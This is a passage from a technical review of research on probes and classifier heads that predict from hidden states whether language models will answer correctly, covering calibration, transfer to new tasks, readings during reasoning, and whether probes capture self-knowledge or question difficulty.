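Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the same split between sums and word problems in open models. The TriviaQA direction had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86 on simple calculations, where Llama 3.3 70B's verbalised confidence did better, and 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K. The cutoff learned from TriviaQA was useless on GSM8K, with accuracies between 50.0% and 50.3% for all six models. No method in the study did well on GSM8K, including verbalised confidence and the text classifier.

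Yang and colleagues' TriviaQA probes had mixed results on mathematics and the two exam datasets. The table compares their Brier scores with those of two rules that predict the same probability for every question. One rule uses the model's accuracy on TriviaQA (the old average), and the other uses its accuracy on the test itself (the new average). The rules' scores are estimates from the published averages.

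| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Olmo-3-7B** | | | | | |
| TriviaQA probe | 0.138 | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.123 |
| Old average | 0.239 | 0.220 | 0.162 | 0.178 | 0.128 |
| New average | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.162 | 0.133 | 0.125 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | | |
| TriviaQA probe | 0.241 | 0.127 | 0.108 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| Old average | 0.151 | 0.137 | 0.268 | 0.153 | 0.140 |
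| New average | 0.041 | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.117 | 0.128 |
| **gpt-oss-20b** | | | | | |
| TriviaQA probe | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.107 | 0.151 |
| Old average | 0.121 | 0.108 | 0.119 | 0.137 | 0.127 |
| New average | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.127 |

The probes beat the old average in 12 of 15 tests, so they would usually help someone with no labels for the new questions. They beat the new average in only four, two of them by less than 0.005. A calibrated head can't do worse than the new average, because its predictions would match the true success rate in each group of questions given the same prediction. Most of these probes had therefore lost calibration, though some margins are small enough to be noise. Qwen3-8B's probe was furthest off on GSM8K, where the model gets 94% right and the probe predicted far less. Yang and colleagues don't report how well the probes ranked questions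 in these transfers, so a probe with a bad score may still have ranked them usefully.

### A new kind of task

LAMBADA asks for the missing last word of a passage instead of the answer to a question. The trivia head's ranking and calibration both got worse on this task. Its AUROC was 0.606, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues found that the head gave uniformly low scores, which can produce a Brier score this high. For example, if a model succeeded on 65% of the passages and a head scored every one at 0.2, the head's Brier score would be 0.43. The head may respond to a passage from a novel as it would to a trivia question with no recognisable subject, but this is a guess.

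The trivia head's results on Python programming fell in between. Its AUROC was 0.687, far below the 0.928 for arithmetic, but its Brier score was better (0.164 against 0.194). This can happen when the head's average prediction happens to be close to the model's average success rate.

Larger models helped with transfer to question types unlike the training questions. On arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python, the AUROC of heads trained only on trivia generally rose as the models grew from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B's directions transferred between more pairs of datasets than the smaller models' did. However, it was the only model of that size they tested, and its trivia direction did worst of the six on GSM8K.

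Gros and Devanbu applied a probe trained only on code written by GPT-4o to 1,200 prose answers from HaluBench, a collection of language model hallucinations in several subjects. This isn't strictly a test of self-knowledge, because the probe used the hidden states of Qwen2.5 Coder 0.5B, a small model that had processed the finished answers but hadn't written them. The probe's AUROC was 0.72, which is surprisingly good given that it hadn't been trained on prose.

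Its probabilities were overconfident. Gros and Devanbu then applied Platt scaling with labels from HaluBench and measured the result as a Brier skill score, the fraction by which a method improves on the constant rule:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier score of the method}}{\text{Brier score of always predicting the average}}$$

The skill score after rescaling was 0.07. If half the answers were hallucinations, the Brier score would be 0.2325, compared with 0.25 for the constant rule. By the same bell-curve estimate as before, a fully calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.72 could reach a skill of about 0.15 on such a set, so the two-parameter correction seems to have left some of the information in the ranking unused. Probes that read higher layers transferred less well to prose than probes that read middle layers.

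### More varied training, or labels from the new field

Training the head on more kinds of questions may help it handle new ones. The best evidence for this is the rise in AUROC on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752, but it comes from one model and one unseen dataset. Yang and colleagues trained a probe on both TriviaQA and GSM8K for each of three models and tested it on five other datasets. In eight of the 15 tests, the mixed probe beat both probes trained on a single dataset. It came between them in two tests and was worse than both in five. Results on AIME improved for all three models. Results on MATH-500, which would be expected to benefit most from added mathematics, got worse for two of them. For Qwen3-8B, the mixed probe scored 0.138 on MATH-500, compared with 0.068 for the probe trained only on GSM8K. More varied training questions help on average, but two datasets are too few to make the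 benefit dependable.

The other remedy is to collect labelled answers from the new field and recalibrate. Gros and Devanbu did this for each programming dataset that they had left out of training. These are the results for lines of code when the probe read the hidden states of Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, which had written the programs:

| Dataset left out | AUROC | Skill before rescaling | Skill after rescaling |
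|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| MBPP+ | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.72 | −0.01 | 0.14 |
| RepoCod | 0.57 | −0.15 | 0.01 |

On MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, the probe's raw probabilities were no better than a constant guess, but rescaling made them useful. On RepoCod, the probe barely ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, so rescaling could do little except pull every score towards the average. The rescaled scores do no harm, but they add no information beyond that average.

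Platt scaling has only two parameters, so it shouldn't need many labels, although Gros and Devanbu used 80% of each dataset. Fifty labelled answers are enough to estimate a model's average accuracy to within about 0.07 (one standard error, at an average of 50%), and an error of that size adds only 0.005 to the Brier score. But the labels have to come from the field where the head will be used, because the four-task head's overconfidence on GSM8K needs the opposite correction to the trivia head's underconfidence. A single head can also err both ways. Olmo-3-7B's TriviaQA probe gave predictions that were too low on GSM8K and too high on SimpleQA, so adding one constant to all its logits would help on one dataset and hurt on the other. A steeper curve might help on both, because the probe's average prediction was already higher on GSM8K (at least 0.56, judging by the Brier scores) than on SimpleQA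 (at most 0.22).

Someone with a few hundred labels could also train a new head, though that may not be enough. The difference-of-means direction needed only 160 trivia questions but more to predict success on calculations, and Yang and colleagues' GPQA probes, trained on 348 questions, failed for two of three models. With a few dozen labels, recalibration is safer, provided that someone first checks that the old ranking still holds.

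### Why trivia heads fail on word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent success at recalling facts and success at arithmetic along different directions. But in their own tests, the trivia direction ranked simple calculations well and failed on problems that take several steps, so the results don't support a split between recall and all arithmetic.

They tested two simpler explanations for the failure, too little training data and the wrong layer. Too little data doesn't explain it, because the AUROC on GSM8K stayed near chance however many trivia questions they used. The choice of layer explains part of it. For Llama 3.3 70B, reading layer 32 instead of layer 76 raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.499 to 0.625. Even with the best layer for each model, no AUROC was above 0.678, and that figure is biased upward because they picked the layer by its score on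 GSM8K.

The hidden state at the end of a word problem contains some information about whether the model will succeed, but the trivia direction doesn't capture it. Directions learned from GSM8K itself sorted its problems with 65% to 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for the trivia direction. Probes trained on MATH also ranked the problems in MATH-500 well.

None of these studies tested the most intuitive explanation, which is that recall is largely settled once the model has read the question, while a solution in several steps can still go wrong later. A model that gets each of five steps right 95% of the time solves the whole problem 77% of the time, and the question alone may offer few clues about which attempts will fail. The low accuracies in the study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues complicate this account. Their models solved only 11% to 44% of GSM8K, while the three models of Yang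 and colleagues solved 93% to 96%. The gap suggests that the former mostly answered without writing out the steps, in which case the direction had to predict whether they could solve a problem without written work. Kadavath and colleagues let their model write out its reasoning, and the trivia head's AUROC of 0.624 was only a little higher. The length and story-like form of the problems could also be the cause, but no experiment has varied them separately.

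Most of these tests start from trivia, so they don't show whether probes also fail in the other direction. Yang and colleagues tested this by applying their MATH probes to TriviaQA. The probes scored 0.23 to 0.32, worse than the new average for all three models, although two of them had worked on AIME. Mathematics thus seems to have its own cues for success, which carry over to other mathematics questions, much as the cues for recall carry over from trivia to cities and birth years.

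## What happens to the score when the model gets a source, a hint or time to reason

Unlike the previous tests, these experiments keep the question fixed and add an article before it, a hint after it, or the model's own reasoning. If the head's score tracks the chance of a right answer, it should rise when the added text helps the model and fall when the text misleads it.

### Adding an article

Kadavath and colleagues' head on a 52-billion-parameter model gave a score of 18% for a question about a rodeo hall of fame established in 2013. When they put a short Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the score rose to 78%. The article opens with the founding date, so the model could find the answer there. The head had not been trained with such articles.

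Kadavath and colleagues repeated this with TriviaQA questions, which come with relevant Wikipedia articles. They cut the longest articles to 7,000 tokens and scored each question with and without its article. The articles raised the average score, and shorter articles raised it more. They suggest that the answer is easier to find in a short article. But short articles may tend to cover obscure subjects, for which the score would start lower and have more room to rise.

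Every article in this experiment contained the answer. The Idaho article also repeats "rodeo", "hall of fame" and "2013" from the question, so the score could have jumped to 78% because the article gave a usable answer or merely because its text was related. Testing an article about another rodeo hall of fame would help to separate the two. The researchers report only the scores, not how often the model answered correctly with the article, so the results don't show whether 78% was too high or too low.

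### Adding a hint

The hint experiment has better controls. Kadavath and colleagues added worked solutions as hints to word problems from GSM8K, a dataset that neither of their two heads had seen in training. In their example, four students collect points towards a class trip, and the hint shows how to calculate each student's total and then the answer, a shortfall of 145 points.

They first cut the hints at fixed fractions of their length. Longer hints generally led to higher scores, more consistently for the head trained on four tasks than for the one trained only on trivia. But a longer hint contains both more of the solution and more text about the problem. A second comparison, using the four-task head, varied the kind of hint:

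| Hint | About the same problem? | Leads to the right answer? | Head's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | Yes | Yes | Highest |
| Wrong solution | Yes | No | Lower than with a correct hint, but apparently still higher than with none |
| Solution to another problem | No | No | Lower than with no hint |

The irrelevant hints rule out the possibility that any worked arithmetic raises the score. Only the wrong hints address the doubt about the articles, because they discuss the right problem without giving the right answer. Their lower scores suggest that the head responds to more than related text. But a wrong hint should often push the score below what it was without a hint. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time unaided and copies a hint 90% of the time, a wrong hint cuts its expected accuracy to 2%.

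Part of the score gap between correct and wrong hints could also come from their style. The correct hints appear to be GSM8K's solutions, while the 52-billion-parameter model wrote the wrong ones. Using the model's own solutions for both the correct and wrong hints would remove this difference.

### What a score should predict before and after an answer

A model that reasons before answering writes its own hints, some of which are wrong. The best prediction before it starts reasoning is its expected accuracy on the question, but once it has answered, it is the chance that this particular answer is right.

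Let $p$ be the expected accuracy and $q$ the chance of being right given the reasoning and the answer. Over many attempts, $q$ averages out to $p$. The expected Brier score of an ideal late prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)] = p(1-p) - \text{Var}(q).$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.6, and $q$ is 0.9 for half of the attempts and 0.3 for the other half. The ideal early prediction then has a Brier score of 0.24, and the ideal late prediction has a score of 0.15. If every attempt had the same $q$, the late prediction would score no better than the early one.

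*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe applied to unfinished reasoning. The probe is trained to predict the share of sampled continuations that reach the right answer, which is the expected accuracy from that point on.

Reasoning can also raise a model's confidence without making that confidence a better sign of whether the answer is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability a model assigned to its eventual answer as it worked on math problems with images. The probability rose at a similar rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

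### Two stated confidences in CALIBER

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write one numerical confidence estimate before reasoning and another after answering. Because these estimates are verbalised confidence and not the output of a head, the study is evidence about training targets but not about what hidden states contain.

The researchers used reinforcement learning on 30,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. Besides rewards for a right answer and the correct format, each attempt earned two calibration rewards:

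$$1-(\text{confidence before}-\text{share of the 32 right})^2, \qquad 1-(\text{confidence after}-\text{this answer's correctness})^2.$$

They then trained comparison models with the two targets swapped. On all three datasets outside mathematics (GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA), the original targets gave a lower ECE for both model sizes. On TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.082 with the original targets and 0.128 with the swapped ones, while the 30-billion-parameter model had 0.111 and 0.256. On held-out mathematics problems, the smaller model had a slightly lower ECE with the swapped targets (0.024 against 0.028).

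These results measure only the confidence given after the answer. They support training that confidence on whether the answer itself is correct, but they don't test the other half of the argument. Both targets have the same ideal prediction for the confidence given before reasoning, as with the training labels for heads.

Finlay and colleagues do publish the average confidence before reasoning, separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting these averages by accuracy gives a rough check on both figures:

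| Dataset | 7B: accuracy | 7B: before | 7B: after | 30B: accuracy | 30B: before | 30B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out mathematics | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| GPQA | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| SimpleQA | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

The larger model starts out about 90% confident on every dataset, including SimpleQA, where it gets 5% right. Its early confidence differs by at most 0.024 between questions it goes on to get right and those it gets wrong, compared with 0.09 to 0.27 after it answers. So nearly all the useful information in this model's confidence appears only after it has reasoned. The smaller model's early confidence is more informative on mathematics and TriviaQA. Neither result shows how well a trained head would have done at the same point.

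### Probing answers along the way

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning at such words and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, grade the answer in each piece. They then trained a small probe on the hidden state at the end of each piece. Since the piece already contains an answer, the probe estimates something closer to P(True) than to P(IK).

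Across six models and four datasets, the probes' ECE on familiar questions ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. The probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the smaller models, had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84 on three mathematics datasets and 0.67 on logic questions. As with question-only heads, ranking declined less than calibration on new datasets. A probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.76 on AIME, 0.04 below one trained on AIME, but its ECE was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the AIME-trained probe.

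Zhang and colleagues also read hidden states before the model had reached the next answer. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the probe classified 79% of answers correctly at its best. Its accuracy was about 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, 10 points lower halfway and 5 points lower just before the end. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that, over whole responses, the confidence signal is generally strongest near the end.

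These figures pool many problems, so a probe can score well partly by detecting which ones are hard. But in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the early hidden states could separate two answers to the same question, even though they added little to a baseline with question features.

The probe was useful for deciding when to stop reasoning. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 88.6% of MATH problems right. Stopping at the first answer with a score above 0.85 used about 24% fewer tokens and gave an accuracy of 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers did worse, with about 82.5% accuracy compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same token use. Zhang and colleagues compared thresholds on the test problems, so someone choosing a threshold in advance might save fewer tokens.

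*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a probe that reads every reasoning step and is calibrated on held-out problems. It catches near misses more often than failures that come from gaps in the model's capability. A stopping rule that relies on this probe may therefore accept some confident answers to problems the model can't solve.

### After the model writes a question

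Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, had a "student" model pause during a mathematics problem and write a question for a "teacher", usually a copy of the same model. Before the teacher replied, a probe used the student's hidden states from before and after the question to predict how often the student's final answer would be right. The probe predicted this better from both states together than from either alone, which suggests that writing the question made some extra information available to it.

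The quality of the predictions is less clear. Luo and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for Qwen3-14B, and conclude that calibration improves with size. But their appendix gives Brier scores of 0.197 and 0.195 for the same two models, and 0.209 for the 4-billion-parameter model between them. It also gives a higher ECE for the largest model (0.154) than for the smallest (0.103). They don't explain why the two sets of results differ, so the paper provides little support for a trend with size. In the appendix, the predictions also correlate only weakly with correctness, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.33 for the three models.

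The probe and a separate model that grades reasoning steps were then used together to decide when the student should ask for help. They flagged 539 attempts. The student's original answer was wrong in 51% of these, compared with 21% when the system intervened without the probe's filter. Yet asking the question and rewriting the step changed accuracy on the flagged attempts by only 0.22 points on average, because the number of right answers spoiled was close to the number of wrong answers corrected.

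### Just after the answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tests a probe at an even later point. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, judged whether each answer was right, and then had a chance to revise it. The probe read the hidden state at the line break directly after the answer, before the instruction to judge it. It predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination of token probability, verbalised confidence and the answer's actual correctness.

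The model approved 68% of its wrong answers, so predicting its verdict isn't the same as predicting correctness. In a harder test on the 856 wrong answers that the model changed, a probe at the same position reached an AUROC of 0.614 at predicting which changes would produce a right answer. The model's token probabilities, verbalised confidence and strength of verdict together reached 0.475, no better than chance.

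The researchers checked whether the line-break signal merely reflected how well the model knew each question. They added P(IK), here the measured share of right answers, to a baseline of token probability, verbalised confidence and verdict. Adding the probe's score raised the AUROC for predicting a right second answer from 0.915 to 0.934, so the hidden state after the answer contains information beyond the model's success rate. But the high baseline implies that this test included many easy cases, in which the model kept an answer that was already right. The test doesn't show that the 0.614 on changed answers would hold with the same control.

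The researchers also found that the directions for predicting the verdict and P(IK) were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.007. This is weaker evidence that the signals are independent, because two probes can be at right angles and still give identical scores. For example, this can happen if two entries of a hidden state always have the same value and each probe uses a different one.

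An intervention showed that the model can use the information at the line break. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages almost eliminated the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring the hidden state at either of two later positions recovered none, although probes could predict the verdict from those positions too.

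### The cost of waiting

A late reading is possible only after the model has written everything before it. That is typically one to three tokens for the trivia answers in the Gemma experiment, but it can be thousands for reasoning models. Luo and colleagues report that Qwen3-14B in thinking mode writes about 4,600 tokens on a MATH-500 problem and 11,900 on an AIME problem. A score at the end can't save that computation, but a system can still use it to decide whether to show the answer or try again.

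Labels for readings taken partway through a solution can also take a lot of work to produce. A finished answer needs only one mark, but estimating expected accuracy from the middle of a solution requires generating and marking several continuations from each point where the probe will be applied.

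## Whether the head reads the model's knowledge or the question's difficulty

A head can predict a model's success from information about the model, such as whether the model has found the fact that the question asks for, or from information about the question, such as how obscure its subject is. In the second case, the head has learned from the labels that the model usually fails on obscure subjects. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this case with an English speaker whose friend Alice dabbles in many languages. Given a list of how often Alice makes mistakes in each language, the English speaker can predict her mistakes by recognizing the language from its sound, without understanding a word.

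Both explanations fit most of the results so far, even the rise in the score when a relevant article comes before the question. An article that contains the answer makes the question easier for any model.

Researchers can separate the model's knowledge from the question's difficulty by training one head on model A's hidden states and another on model B's, both to predict whether A answers correctly. Both heads can learn A's usual weaknesses, such as poor knowledge of sport, from the labels. If the head trained on A's states uses only information about the question, the head trained on B's should predict A's success about as well, or better if B represents questions more fully. If A's states also contain information about what A knows, the head trained on them should have an advantage.

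### Two models with different pretraining

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture. One was pretrained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single pass mixed with a larger set of lower-quality web text. They trained a head for each model on that model's answers to TriviaQA questions. The table shows the heads' average scores on the questions that only one of the models answered correctly.

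| | Only A is right (650 questions) | Only B is right (826 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| A's head | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's head | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each head scored its own model's successes 5 to 7 points higher than the other model's. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3, these differences are more than three standard errors, so they are probably not due to chance. But this experiment changed the states and the labels together. If A answers more sport questions correctly, training on A's labels would lead its head to score sport questions higher, even without information about A's state.

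A second experiment changed only the model. Kadavath and colleagues trained heads on each model's labels twice, starting once from A and once from B:

| Starting model | Predicting A: AUROC (Brier) | Predicting B: AUROC (Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 (0.149) | 0.846 (0.158) |
| B | 0.863 (0.150) | 0.872 (0.144) |

Starting from B helped to predict B's success, but starting from A didn't help to predict A's. One possible explanation is that B is a slightly better starting point for any such head. Let $g$ be that general advantage, and let $s$ be the advantage of predicting one's own success, assumed equal for both models. The two columns then give

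$$s-g\approx 0.000,\qquad s+g\approx 0.026,$$

so $s$ and $g$ are both about 0.013. On this account A does have an advantage on its own questions, but B's general advantage cancels it. The estimate comes from just four AUROCs without error bars, and other explanations are possible. Either way, most of what the heads predicted was available from either model. Kadavath and colleagues found similar results when they used only the questions on which the models differed.

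### Other models as predictors

Later studies found even less advantage for a model's own states. Kapoor and colleagues trained models to judge whether an answer was right, and Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did. On open-ended MMLU, classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which don't depend on the model that answered, did about as well as the study's frozen probes.

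All these predictors were given the proposed answer. A model that knows the right answer can spot a wrong one, whichever model wrote it, so Mistral's lead may come from knowing more. That lead shows that judging answers doesn't require self-knowledge, but it's weak evidence about a head that is given only the question.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on about 10,000 labelled examples to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen being the stronger model on MMLU, where it got 83.5% of questions right against Llama's 78.3%. When the predictors saw only the questions, Qwen's lead disappeared. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's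 with 78.2%.

Llama gets 78.3% of the questions right, so a rule that always predicts success would be about as accurate as either model. The two accuracies don't show how well either model ranks the questions.

Xiao and colleagues have better evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on eight models' records of correct and incorrect answers, and compared it with copies trained on one model's record each. With only the questions as input, the shared predictor was about 2 points more accurate, so the models must succeed on many of the same questions. However, it also had eight times as many labels as each copy, which may account for some of the gain. When the input included the answers, the shared predictor predicted the success of Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training, with an AUROC of 0.876, against 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

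### How much the question alone predicts

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier to predict from a question's text whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer it correctly. The classifier's input was the question's embedding from sBERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters. A model that small stores few facts, so the classifier has to rely mainly on the question's topic and form. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

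Seo and colleagues identify several shortcuts behind these scores. One is the subject area, because a model may do well in science and badly in history. Another is the type of question, since LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions in the Mintaka dataset but only 40% of those with a numerical answer. A third comes from faulty labels. In the ParaRel dataset, "physics" is the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, so "mathematics" counts as an error although he worked in both. A head can improve its test result by learning to give low scores to all questions about a person's field of work, without detecting what the model knows.

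They then removed some of these shortcuts by leaving out certain question types or testing on subject areas absent from the training data. The table compares the text classifier's AUROC with that of a small neural network reading LLaMA-3-8B's hidden states.

| Dataset | Question text only | Hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
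| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, fewer question types and new subject areas | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA, without two-option questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subject areas | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

Both methods did worse on new subject areas, as the text classifier of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did on new datasets. But the method using hidden states still did better than the other in every comparison, and its lead doubled on ParaRel.

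This difference, which Seo and colleagues treat as the part of the score that comes from the model's awareness of its own knowledge, may include information about the question that sBERT was too small to extract. For example, sBERT can't distinguish a famous footballer from an obscure one if it has never learned about either, whereas another large language model could. The subtraction can also err in the other direction, because it attributes everything that both methods can predict to the question. If a model knows little history and its hidden states reflect that, the subtraction still attributes this signal to the question, because the text classifier can also learn that the model tends to miss history questions.

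### Recalling something false

A third line of evidence comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. For example, Barack Obama was born in Honolulu but began his political career in Chicago. A model that strongly associates him with Chicago may name that city for both, and its internal process may be much the same for the wrong answer as for the right one.

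To test this, they collected LLaMA-3-8B's completions for 12,293 factual statements and divided them as follows:

1. Mark each completion right or wrong.
2. Block the attention from the subject's name, which stops later positions from drawing on the name's hidden states.
3. Measure how much the model's probabilities for the next word change.
4. Take the average change for right answers as a threshold, and call a wrong answer "associated" if its change is larger and "unassociated" if it is not.

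There were 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Existing detectors separated unassociated errors from right answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but their AUROCs for associated errors were only 0.48 to 0.69. After being trained to refuse, the model refused in 82% of the unassociated cases and only 33% of the associated ones.

Part of this contrast comes from the sorting rule, which picks out wrong answers that depend on the subject about as much as right ones do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule explains one of the similarities they found. They also altered the hidden states of the subject's name and the last token, which the rule doesn't use, and associated errors again responded like right answers.

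These results don't favour difficulty over self-knowledge, since how strongly a model recalls something depends on that model. But they do limit what the self-knowledge could be, because a head may detect that the model recalls information about Obama without detecting that it has the wrong city. Associated errors made up 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors on the most-viewed subjects on Wikipedia.

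### Probes on a model's own states and on its peers'

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues ran the most direct version of the swap with question-only probes in *Masked by Consensus* (April 2026). They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three factual-recall datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K, a newer set of school word problems similar to GSM8K). To predict each model's success, they trained "self-probes" on its own hidden states at the last token of the question and "external probes" on the states of the other two models and of a large embedding model. They read every fifth layer and averaged the AUROCs.

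On the full test sets, self-probes did not generally outperform the best external probe. Gemma's self-probes were slightly better on factual questions, but Gemma's states were also good at predicting the other models' success, which suggests that Gemma represents questions better in general.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics. A probe that perfectly predicted Gemma's success on factual questions would therefore be right about Llama about 80% of the time, even with no information about Llama. So they also compared the probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

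Shared difficulty is much less useful on such questions. Suppose that at some level of difficulty model M succeeds with probability $p_M$ and model N with probability $p_N$, independently. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{only M right})}{P(\text{only N right})}=\frac{p_M/(1-p_M)}{p_N/(1-p_N)}.$$

If M's odds of success are twice N's on easy and hard questions alike, knowing how hard a question is doesn't help in guessing which of the two models got it right.

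On these questions, self-probes beat external probes in all nine combinations of a model and a factual dataset, but they had no such lead in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues repeated the tests after adding a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, both as a model to predict and as a source of hidden states. The table shows the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best probe on another language model in the repeated tests.

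| Model predicted | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | +0.017 | +0.023 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | +0.002 | +0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.005 | +0.016 | −0.004 |
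| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.014 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

The leads on disagreements were statistically significant for all four models on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only for Llama on Mintaka.

Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%, meaning that the self-probe closes about 5% of the gap between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score, not that it gains 5 points of AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe's lead of 0.034 is 6.8% of that gap, so the gap is 0.5, which puts the external probe at chance and the self-probe at about 0.53. The same calculation gives self-probe AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57 for the three smaller models on the factual datasets, and reading the best layer raises them to only 0.53 to 0.59. When two models disagree about a fact, a model's own hidden states are therefore barely better than chance at predicting whether it is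 right.

The self-probes' lead was near zero in the early layers and became reliable about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. This fits the idea that the extra information comes from recalling facts, which models do largely in the middle layers. What a model memorises depends on its training data, so two equally capable models can remember different facts.

In another test, Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of the names and nouns in it. Probes on these lists kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance AUROC on the factual datasets, so familiarity with the things named accounts for much of the signal. On GSM1K, their AUROC fell to chance, presumably because phrases such as "savings account" don't show how hard a calculation is.

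The mathematics result applies only to the model's states at the end of the question. Its states could contain more information about whether it will succeed once it is writing out its working, which could run to 2,048 tokens here.

### Whether selecting disagreements creates the gap

Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all the questions and used the disagreements, where exactly one of the two models succeeds, only for testing. An external probe trained only on disagreements could score very well without any information about Llama, by detecting that Gemma will succeed and predicting that Llama will fail.

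Training on all the questions has the opposite effect. Suppose Llama and Gemma are both right on 40% of questions and both wrong on 40%, and each is the only one right on 10%. Suppose also that Llama's states contain no information about whether Llama will succeed, while Gemma's states perfectly predict Gemma's success. A probe trained on Gemma's states to predict Llama's success learns that Llama usually succeeds when Gemma does.

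| Probe predicting Llama's success | AUROC on all questions | AUROC on disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's states | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemma's states, trained on all questions | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gemma's states, trained on disagreements | – | 1 |

On disagreements, the self-probe leads by 0.5 although Llama's states contain nothing useful, because selecting disagreements makes Gemma's information about itself hurt the external probe. Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that disagreements are harder questions. They reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the external probes lost more. That doesn't answer the problem in the example, where selection also hurts the external probe more.

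The selection can therefore inflate the gap or lead readers to credit it to the wrong model, but it is unlikely to create a gap from shared difficulty alone. If two models' states contained only the same facts about the question, and the probes extracted those facts equally well, both probes would give the same scores on any set of questions. The example works only if Gemma's states contain information about Gemma's own success, which is the relevant kind of self-knowledge, but in Gemma rather than Llama. The factual results are fair evidence that some model-specific information exists, but they don't measure how much each model has. A cleaner test would train one probe on both models' states, using all the questions, and check how much the score drops when the predicted model's own states are left out.

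### Two answers to the same question

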